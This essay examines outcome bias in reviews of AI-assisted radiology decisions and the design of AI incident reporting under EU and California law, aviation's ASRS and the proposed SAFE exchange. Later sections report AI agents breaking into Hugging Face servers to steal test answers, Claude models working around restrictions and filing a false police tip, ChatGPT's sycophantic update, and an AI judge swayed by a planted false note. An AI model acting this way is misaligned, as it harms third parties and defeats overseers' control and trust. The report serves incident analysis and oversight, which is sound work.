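Blinding reviewers to the outcome fails if every case they review ended badly, because they can guess the outcome. The coordinator should therefore add similar cases in which a radiologist dismissed a flag and the patient was fine.

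Studies disagree on whether judging two people side by side reduces outcome bias. Sezer and colleagues expected this to make judgments fairer, but participants gave the results more weight. The same happened when people recommended how to divide money between investment managers. In Kneer and Machery's *No luck for moral luck*, however, the vast majority of participants who judged both a lucky and an unlucky person found them equally blameworthy. Outcomes affected blame only when separate groups judged the two, although outcomes had a more persistent effect on punishment.

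The difference probably comes from the pairs. Kneer and Machery paired two people who had done the same thing, so comparing them made it obvious that only luck differed. Sezer and colleagues paired people who had behaved differently, and the one who had behaved worse got the better result. Real cases usually differ in several ways, so they are closer to Sezer and colleagues' pairs. Reviewers should therefore not see how any case ended, and should rate each file before opening the next. Nobody seems to have tested adding harmless cases to an incident review, so the argument for adding them rests on what blinding requires.

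The mixture can also mislead reviewers. If the coordinator puts one real bleed among nine false alarms, 10% of the files contain a bleed, compared with about 1% of dismissed flags in the example. Reviewers who guess how the coordinator chose the files may rate every dismissal as too risky. The coordinator should tell them the hospital's own rate and that the selection doesn't reflect it, and sometimes send out a set with no bleeds.

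Harmless cases also show how the department normally works. If the reviewers object to most of the other dismissals too, the radiologist in the case under review did what colleagues usually do.

### Argue for the alternatives

Asking people how things could have turned out differently is the classic remedy for hindsight bias. In an experiment Slovic and Fischhoff published in 1977, people who learned the first result of a scientific study thought later trials were more likely to repeat it than did people who knew only the possible results. The gap shrank when people who knew the result also had to think about how they would have explained the opposite one.

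In 1988, Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. The researchers told some participants which diagnosis was supposedly correct and asked what probability they would have given it without knowing that. Hindsight bias was less common among those who first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right. This is the most useful experiment for a hospital because the participants were professionals and the task took only a few minutes.

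But asking reviewers for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias, apparently because the alternatives were hard to think of. One or two reasons for each explanation are enough.

In all these experiments, the people who benefited already knew the outcome. Blinded reviewers need the step less, though it may stop them from settling on the first explanation they think of. The step matters most when reviewers can't be blinded, for example because the case has been in the news.

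### Reveal the ending and record what changes

Forensic laboratories have a model for releasing information in stages, which Dror and colleagues call linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records what the crime scene mark shows before seeing the suspect's print, and may then revise that record only within set limits. Dror's fingerprint experiment shows why an examiner shouldn't know too much too early, but it doesn't test the whole method.

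An incident review can copy it. After the reviewers hand in their ratings, they read the scans, learn what happened to the patient, and answer the same questions again. They may change a rating only if they name a fact about that night that the file lacked. For example, if the surgeon's notes describe a very large bleed, the reviewers would have a legitimate reason to ask whether the radiologist really looked, but the severity of the patient's brain damage would not be one.

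If no new fact supports a change from the blinded rating, that rating stands as the finding on the person, and the review reports both ratings. Without both on record, people may not notice that the outcome affected the verdict, because reviewers may not mention it in their written comments, as happened with the supervisors in van Sassen and colleagues' study.

Over several reviews, the hospital can also use these records to measure its own outcome bias. If ratings usually fall after reviewers learn of a bad outcome and rise after they learn of a good one, its unblinded reviews are probably unfair too.

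### Look for system causes last

The reviewers can now use everything they know about the outcome, because the aim is to prevent another missed bleed. But one case is a poor basis for a new rule, since a good practice sometimes fails by chance.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured this problem in AI models. The experiment used 256 invented workplace tasks, such as sending invoices, each with two tools that could do the job and a long record showing which was more reliable. A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed by chance, then wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model received the lesson and the full record, and chose a tool for the next run. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they received an irrelevant note instead of the lesson.

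Nakayashiki then changed the instructions for writing lessons. Adding three sentences that told the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand lowered the figure to 7.5%. The figure was 3.1% with a different instruction, which was worded the same way after successes and failures and invited the model to state that nothing needed to change. The study can't show whether the identical wording or the invitation helped.

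Models choosing between tools are very different from a hospital committee. Still, hospital investigations tend to end in reminders and retraining whether or not these would have helped, so it seems sensible to give reviewers an explicit option to recommend no change. Reviewers should also check whether any supposed cause was also present in the past year's harmless dismissals before recommending a new rule.

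### What researchers have tested on AI-assisted decisions

Most of the procedure comes from research on other kinds of decision.

| Step | Source of the evidence | Tested on AI-assisted decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the standard | People judging fair and selfish choices | No |
| Judge the file without its ending | Doctors judging colleagues, fingerprint examiners | No |
| Estimate the chances | Doctors at case conferences | In part: researchers gave mock jurors the AI's error rates |
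| Mix in cases that ended well | No direct test, and mixed evidence on judging people side by side | No |
| Argue for the alternatives | Students and neuropsychologists | No |
| Reveal the ending and record changes | Forensic practice, with no test of the whole method | No |
| Look for system causes last | AI models writing lessons after a chance failure | No |

The mock jurors who became more lenient when they learned the AI's error rates all knew about the harm, so the error rates helped even without blinding. A hospital that can do nothing else should at least show its reviewers the error rates.

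Otherwise, the procedure depends on reviewers of AI-assisted decisions behaving like reviewers of other decisions. That seems likely, though a correct AI flag in the file might make the outcome harder to set aside than it was in these experiments, which would make blinding more important.

### The missed bleed under this procedure

In an invented review of the running example, a stroke doctor, a radiologist and a patient representative who know nothing about the case agree that the harm of missing a bleed is 80 times the burden of a second read. A second read is then worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above 1.25%. The hospital had no rule requiring one.

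The coordinator collects ten files in which a radiologist dismissed a flag, including this one, and removes everything recorded after each decision. Three radiologists from another hospital receive the tool's error rates and review the files separately. For this file, they estimate that 8, 10 and 12 out of 1,000 such patients would have a bleed. All three estimates are below the threshold, and all three reviewers rate the dismissal as defensible. As evidence for a bleed, they note that the symptoms came on suddenly, and as evidence for other explanations, that the tool often flags calcium.

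They object to a different file, in which a radiologist dismissed a flag even though the patient was taking blood thinners. That patient was fine, and nobody had investigated the case.

Next, the reviewers read the ten scans, and all three see the bleed. This is weaker evidence against the radiologist who missed it than it seems. If careful radiologists miss 5% of bleeds at random, three careful reviewers have an 86% chance of all seeing a bleed that a careful colleague missed.

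The coordinator then tells them about the brain damage and asks them again for the estimates they would have made that night. This time they answer 8, 15 and 25 out of 1,000, and two of them call the dismissal a mistake. Neither can name a fact that the file lacked, so the earlier rating stands. Finally, the reviewers look at the department and learn that nobody tells radiologists which dismissed flags turn out to be real.

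The finding could be this short:

> The radiologist missed a bleed that most colleagues would have seen. Careful radiologists miss about one bleed in 20, and this one did a full reading, according to the viewing log. Dismissing the flag without a second read was defensible, because the chance of a bleed was about 1%, below the agreed threshold of 1.25%. All three reviewers thought so before they knew the outcome. Two changed their minds afterwards but cited no new evidence. The hospital had no rule on second reads and gave no feedback on dismissed flags. The head of radiology will introduce both by June and check the results after six months.

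The difference between 1% and 1.25% is small, and a ratio of 110 would have reversed the verdict. That is a good reason to have people who don't know the case choose the ratio, and to state it in the finding so that the family and the radiologist can dispute it.

### Cost, leaks and small organisations

This procedure takes too long to use for every incident. At the pace of the doctors in Plaum and colleagues' study, a reviewer could get through ten short written cases in less than an hour. But real files are longer, and the coordinator has to find nine comparable cases and edit them all, which could take days.

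A hospital can reserve the full procedure for cases where someone's job or reputation depends on the verdict. In many other cases, it doesn't need to judge the person, and Gordon lists abstaining from judgement among the possible remedies. If the hospital can afford only part of the procedure, a single blinded reviewer is probably the best use of the money, because blinded review has the strongest evidence of any step.

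Blinding can also fail, because many files reveal the outcome. Somebody who writes a summary after the diagnosis will naturally describe the early symptoms as though they pointed to a bleed. A thick file or a lawyer's letter is just as revealing. The same problem affects test cases built from hospital records for medical AI, and *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) audits how hindsight gets into them. The coordinator should use only entries timestamped before the decision.

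To check the blinding, the coordinator can ask the reviewers to guess which of the ten files ended badly. Three reviewers guessing at random would all pick the right file about once in 1,000 attempts. If all three pick it, the file either contained clues to the outcome or looked the most dangerous, and their reasons should help show which.

Some cases are so well known that reviewers can't be blinded to the outcome. Anybody reviewing the Tempe crash would have recognised it after reading one sentence. Reviewers of such a case can still write down the standard, estimate the chances and argue for the alternatives, but their verdict deserves less confidence, and they should state in the finding that they knew the outcome.

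In a small organisation, such as a clinic with four doctors, everybody quickly hears about the bleed, and the only person qualified to review the decision may be a friend or a rival of the person who made it. Two clinics could exchange files with the names removed, or a professional body could run a pool of reviewers. Brownback and Kuhn's experiment suggests that using an outsider is not enough if that person already knows the outcome. Even a phone call helps if the caller describes the case up to the decision, asks what the other doctor would have done, and only then explains why they are calling.

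### AI models as reviewers

An organisation without spare reviewers could give the file to a language model, but the most closely related studies give reasons for caution, particularly with older models. No published experiment seems to have tested language models as reviewers of AI-assisted decisions by changing only the outcome in an incident file.

Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes an experiment by Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier in which GPT-4 answered as 500 invented clinicians. It rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of cases when the patient did badly, and in none when the patient did well. Wang and Redelmeier call this hindsight bias, but it looks more like outcome bias because the model rated the treatment itself, not its odds of success. The 85-point gap is larger than the 40-point drop among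 Plaum and colleagues' doctors.

Warning a model about cognitive biases was no more useful than warning people. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) asked a GPT model to keep such biases in mind. Its answers became 50% longer and mentioned biases more than 100 times as often, which could easily make them seem careful, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%.

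Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments on four models of that period, including GPT-4, and found that the models tended to exaggerate effects found in people. Nakayashiki notes that hindsight affected the models' judgements of legal responsibility much more than it affected people's.

Newer models do better on simpler tests. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated the chances before learning an outcome, and again after learning one and being told to set it aside. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings), estimates for the learned outcome fell slightly, which could be overcorrection and would also be an error in a review. Without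 the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher. The situations involved no injured patient and nobody to blame, so we can't tell from this result how the same models would judge a radiologist.

Most of the other evidence on hindsight in models comes from tasks that are just as unlike a review. For instance, the hindsight test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) checks whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value after the model has seen that value.

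AI reviewers also tend to blame someone. Du and Chen gave language models 300 simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault and asked a neutral question that allowed "NONE" as an answer. The models named somebody every time. These were open models from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but a hospital that uses a model to look for human error should first test it on cases where nobody made one.

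A hint in the file can change the verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that inspected the same database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. A manager's covering email in an incident file could have the same effect. AI judges could also make the opposite error and miss a faulty step when the final answer is unaffected, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines whether they detect such steps. A review needs judges that do, because some faulty decisions, such as the dismissed flag for the patient on blood thinners, do no harm.

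So a model should get only the blinded file, without anyone's opinion of the case. Telling it to reason as if it didn't know the outcome is less safe. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models told to answer from an earlier date often still use what became known later. A model is also a poor blinded reviewer of a famous accident, because it may have learned the outcome in training and use it. It shouldn't review its own output either, because AI judges tend to prefer their own work.

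Unlike a person, a model can judge the same case many times without remembering the last one. The hospital can run a file in fresh sessions, half with a good ending and half with a bad one, and count how often the verdict changes. Nakayashiki's whole experiment cost $543 for about 124,000 requests. A hospital file is much longer than Nakayashiki's questions, but 200 runs would still cost far less than a day of a radiologist's time. Any difference in verdicts between the two endings measures the model's outcome bias on the hospital's own kind of case, which is hard to measure in its staff.

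## What makes staff and companies report AI failures honestly?

The cases reviewers can judge depend on what staff and companies report. The best evidence on how to encourage honest reports comes from aviation, where pilots describe their own mistakes to a body that can't punish them. Most laws on AI incidents instead make companies report after serious harm, so the failures people hear about depend partly on luck.

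### What goes missing when harm triggers the report

Suppose radiologists at several hospitals dismiss 1,060 AI flags in a year without a second read. In 1,000 of these cases, the chance of a bleed is 1%. In the other 60, the patient takes blood thinners and the chance is 5%. Under the earlier 2% threshold for a second read, the 1,000 dismissals were defensible and the 60 were mistakes. If the hospitals report only missed bleeds, the average year looks like this.

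| | Patient was bleeding (reported) | Patient was not bleeding (not reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Defensible dismissals | 10 | 990 |
| Mistaken dismissals | 3 | 57 |

Ten of the 13 reported "failures" were reasonable decisions with bad luck, and blinded reviewers could clear them. However, 57 of the 60 mistakes left no trace, so nobody reports them and no review can find them. Readers might also wrongly conclude from the reports that radiologists should never dismiss a flag, because all 13 describe a radiologist dismissing a correct one. But 1,047 of the 1,060 flags were false.

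Harm is still a clue, because mistakes make up about 6% of the dismissals but 23% of the reports.

Reporting near misses helps, but less than one might expect. If a second doctor spots the bleed before anyone gives t-PA, staff can easily see that something nearly went wrong. But a patient on blood thinners who wasn't bleeding was never in danger from a missed bleed, so the radiologist may see nothing to report. To find the 57, a hospital has to base the trigger for reporting on what people did, for example by listing every case in which a radiologist dismissed a flag for a patient on blood thinners without a second read. Wei and Heim mention breaches of procedure as one possible trigger, alongside outcomes and the behaviour of the system. The software could produce this list without anyone having to report themselves.

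A harm threshold also discards most of the available information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. However, a threshold can also be too low, because people can't learn from reports they don't have time to read.

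### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are the two laws that matter most here, and both decide what must be reported mainly by harm. The EU Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The rest of the Act regulates risks before anything goes wrong, but *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* points out that lawmakers defined a serious incident as a risk that has already materialised.

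*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by somebody tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or by the developer losing control of the model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

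| | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Is harm required? | Yes | Yes, except for some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after the provider or user organisation becomes aware | 15 days after discovery |
| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death, 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
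| Position in December 2026 | The reporting article applies, but the high-risk rules it depends on do not | In force since January 2026 |

The EU deadlines come from the European Commission's official copy of the amended *Article 73*. A provider must report once it finds a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that might affect the evidence.

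The EU's position is confusing because lawmakers postponed only part of the Act. Most of it, including Article 73, began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duty seems to bind hardly anyone. The Commission was also supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but it had issued only a draft by the summer of 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

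Even after 2028, the missed bleed would probably not produce a report under Article 73. For medical devices, the article covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and harm to patients stays under the EU's medical device regulation. That regulation defines reportable events more broadly, including those that might have led to death or serious harm. But it applies to faults in the device, and the AI in the running example flagged the bleed correctly, so the regulation would not cover this case either.

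Lawmakers did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the large models behind most chatbots, as National Law Review notes. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for these models have promised to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This reassurance falls short of a safe harbour, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice.

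In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under California's law, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators instead.

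Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, however, think it is far from clear whether the breach triggered reporting duties under California, New York or Illinois law. If Snow is right, a developer whose several hundred agents attack another company doesn't have to report it as long as the damage stays below a very high limit. The damage depends partly on what the agents happen to find on the servers.

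Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, had sponsored a broader bill that the governor vetoed. Wiener says the veto was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). But Sidhu and colleagues note that New York adopted California's definition, so companies there will have to report the same narrow set of events, though more quickly.

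### Learning, accountability and the pilots' reporting system

Organisations collect reports either to learn from them or to hold somebody responsible. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine American industries and found that few serve both aims, because the two usually require opposite designs. People won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each aim.

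The standard example of a learning system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which grew out of a crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, started a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

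A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a written account. NASA's analysts read it, sometimes call the reporter for details, and remove the names. The reporter gets a dated slip as proof of the report. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database, warns the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and publishes lessons in a bulletin called CALLBACK.

The reporter also gets limited protection. If the FAA later finds out about the violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not normally impose a fine or a suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and cannot involve a crime or an accident. The pilot must also have filed the report within ten days, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

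In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using the reporting system after briefly entering restricted airspace. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, so Accascina heard permission to enter when the controller had said to stay out. No harm resulted, but the same mix-up could kill somebody on another day, and a system that recorded only harmful events would have missed it.

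The protection still depends partly on luck. If two pilots make the same mistake, such as mishearing an instruction, the one who strays into empty sky keeps the protection and the one who hits another aircraft loses it. There are good reasons to exclude accidents, since official investigators look into them anyway and a grieving family would be unlikely to accept immunity granted for filling in a form.

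According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source picked up. This shows that pilots trust the system and that their reports contain useful information, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but better engines, training and collision warnings arrived too, and there is no similar aviation industry without an ASRS to compare against. Researchers also can't use the database to measure how common a mistake is, because pilots choose what to report, and those who fear a penalty have the most reason to file.

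The American railways are the closest comparison to aviation. Their regulator set up a similar confidential system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's name and the promise of confidentiality were therefore not enough to get most companies to take part. Wei and Heim attribute part of the difference to the FAA's effort to involve the aviation industry from the start.

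Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim describe Kesari's 2023 study of American data breach laws. When companies had to report breaches to state attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there stayed silent even when thieves had also stolen the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints. So fear of a regulator can make companies more careful, but they will also use any gap in the definition of a reportable breach.

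A simple calculation shows why the two approaches suit different events. A company that discovers a failure nobody else knows about has a financial reason to report it only if:

cost of reporting < chance of being found out × extra cost of having hidden it

Suppose someone who hides a failure has an 80% chance of being found out after a death, because the family and the police will ask questions. The extra penalty for hiding it then has to be only 1.25 times what they would lose by reporting it. If the chance is 5% after a near miss, the extra penalty has to be 20 times that loss, and few penalties for a harmless event are that severe. A legal duty with penalties can therefore work for serious harm, but for near misses it is more practical to reduce what people lose by reporting, through confidentiality and a safe harbour. Wei and Heim reach a similar division, with mandatory reports for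 severe harm and voluntary ones for the rest.

For individual staff, the main deterrent is personal risk. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified, and of reprisals, is a primary reason people don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. A radiologist in a small department may reasonably think that everyone will recognise the case. Hospitals that follow a just culture promise fair treatment, but the radiologist has to believe the promise before a serious case has tested it. Trusting in fair treatment would be easier if the report went to a body outside the hospital that doesn't decide on promotions or contracts.

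Staff reports matter even where software monitors the system. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The radiologists in the running example are probably the only people who know they have stopped looking at the flags.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

The AI industry has a proposal modelled on the pilots' system. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike.

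Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists the main terms of the draft, which covers security incidents involving AI agents. Members would report when an AI gets into somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the probing is unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. An agent that broke into a server and did no damage would count, so reporting would depend much less on luck than it does under California's law. A company would have to report even if the agent thought it was in a simulation, because under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

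Members would have to keep the prompts, step-by-step records of the agent's actions and tool use, and the identities, permissions and credentials involved. They would tell affected organisations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public account would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, compared the software that runs an agent, and can monitor everything the agent does, to an aircraft's flight recorder.

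There is no safe harbour, and the alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but companies have so far agreed only to discuss a draft, which is much easier than submitting an embarrassing report.

Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, raised the same problem. Pilots report to ASRS partly because it protects them from penalties, and Flores doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies that protection after a summer in which agents escaped. He also argued that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft go off course even if nobody reports it, whereas outsiders usually can't see what an AI company's agents are doing. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which doesn't exist now.

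Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because SAFE's members would run it and governments could attend only as "non-controlling observers". The lessons might also stay inside the membership, whereas anybody can read the ASRS database. Accascina wants individual reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, and doesn't want the company involved to be the only judge of whether publication is safe. The Linux Foundation answers that the draft provides for independent governance, so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings.

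A safe harbour for companies is harder to defend than one for pilots, because a company may have saved money by skipping a safeguard, while a pilot gains little from mishearing an instruction. One compromise would be to stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but still let them investigate and let victims sue. Wei and Heim have other doubts about copying aviation. AI companies compete fiercely, guard their technical data and have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes. A relationship as close as the one between the FAA and the airlines might also look like regulatory capture in AI, with the industry steering its regulator.

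SAFE was open for public comment in August, and no one seems to have announced since then that it has started work or received a report. Even if it starts, it would not cover the brain scan case, because no agent attacked anything. Its evidence list, like the EU's logging rules, leaves out what the AI's user knew.

### Public databases of AI incidents

The best-known public database of AI failures is the AI Incident Database, whose founders also took aviation as their model. Its definition of an incident includes events that nearly caused harm. But volunteers and editors build it mostly from news reports, and journalists seldom cover a harmless mistake that nobody outside a hospital noticed. The database therefore misses many of the same events as a law based on harm.

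Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed the 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in the database in March 2025. Only 48 incidents included a public response from a company or person allegedly responsible. The editors had begun tagging such responses in 2023, hoping companies would add technical detail, but only 5.8% of the incidents added since then had one. Companies that were easy to identify were no more forthcoming, and many incidents involving big technology firms drew little or no formal response.

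Richards and colleagues accept that the database is badly skewed and that engineers can learn little from it about why systems fail. They think it is more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. They contrast it with the Uber crash in Tempe, from which another researcher could derive 24 sources of risk because official investigators had published the details.

In its entry on the Hugging Face hack, for example, the AI Incident Database lists articles from The Washington Post and The New York Times next to accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The collection is helpful, but readers learn only what those companies and journalists decided to publish.

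### What companies publish about their own failures

AI companies have begun to publish detailed accounts of their failures, covering model releases and the behaviour of AI agents. None covers staff who followed or overrode an AI's advice, so they have little direct bearing on the radiologist's case. But they show how companies describe what they knew and when, and reviewers of any decision need to find out the same things.

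In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, later said this was the wrong decision, and promised to give such doubts more weight.

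OpenAI was honest to mention the testers, because the story would have looked better without them. But as with the flag on the brain scan, the importance of their doubts depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious problem, and testers have doubts about 80% of those and 20% of the others. An update that testers doubt then has a 17% chance of a serious problem. That would usually justify a week's delay, since a flattering chatbot can do real damage to people in a crisis. If testers had doubts about 60% of the harmless updates, the chance would be only about 7%, and ignoring the doubts would be easier to defend. OpenAI gave no such figures. It also had no test for sycophancy among those it used to decide on releases. That criticism is better supported because it doesn't depend on knowing how the release turned out.

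In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on near misses and minor incidents. During tests and internal work, its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

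"Minimal" describes the actual damage, which was small largely because of luck. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam. If an officer had believed it, the police might have wasted weeks or questioned an innocent person, even though the model would have done the same thing. Anthropic's decision to cut off internet access reflects the risk better than the word "minimal" does.

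According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), the Philadelphia police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic can fairly reply that it published a case that had caused almost no harm and might otherwise have stayed unknown. But the police had to deal with the tip, and they could have checked it much sooner if they had known where it came from.

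The complaint covers both slow detection and slow reporting, but the legal deadlines limit only the reporting. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and in the EU the clock starts when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of it. A company that rarely examines its logs can take months to find a problem and still report on time. A fair account should therefore state when the event happened, when anyone at the company first noticed something odd, and when the company told the people affected. By Flores's account, Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, which is quick. Flores also alleged that Anthropic began checking its own logs only after OpenAI's disclosure. If that is right, one company's honest report exposed failures at another, which is a strong argument for sharing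 reports.

A company that publishes twenty incidents can look more dangerous than a competitor that publishes none, though the competitor may not have looked for any. Regulators and journalists who rank companies by the number of published incidents would discourage them from reporting. It would be fairer to ask how a company searched for incidents and how many of those it disclosed were already public.

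### The OpenAI dismissals

Published reports depend on employees willing to raise problems. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

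The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

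Outsiders can't settle who is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, what the policies allowed and how the company had treated similar cases. Both accounts could be partly true, since an AI company has good reasons to protect sensitive information and an employee can break a rule while raising a valid concern. It would help to know whether OpenAI has dismissed people who shared similar information in the same way but had nothing critical to say. Such dismissals would make the company's explanation much more credible, while evidence that it tolerated this from others would do the same for the researchers' account.

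The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Somebody who is deciding whether to tell an evaluator about a worrying test result knows only that three safety researchers lost their jobs after a dispute involving an evaluator. If that person isn't sure which disclosures are allowed, silence is the safest choice. That silence would be bad for OpenAI too, even if its decision was justified, because its managers also rely on staff to report problems. So far, though, the researchers have only expressed a fear of this chilling effect, and there are no public figures on whether employees have become less willing to speak up.

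California's law gives such employees some protection, but less than its supporters advertised. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law protects staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover an engineer on another team who notices a problem, or a concern about a smaller risk.

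A pilot, by contrast, knows before filing a report where to send it, what NASA will remove from it, and which penalties the FAA will waive. An AI company could similarly state in writing what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, and let somebody other than the employee's manager decide doubtful cases. A hospital could do the same for a radiologist who wants to report a dismissed flag or warn the software's maker about false alarms. Such rules would also protect the employer, since it could show that it had punished someone for breaking a clear rule and not for what they reported.
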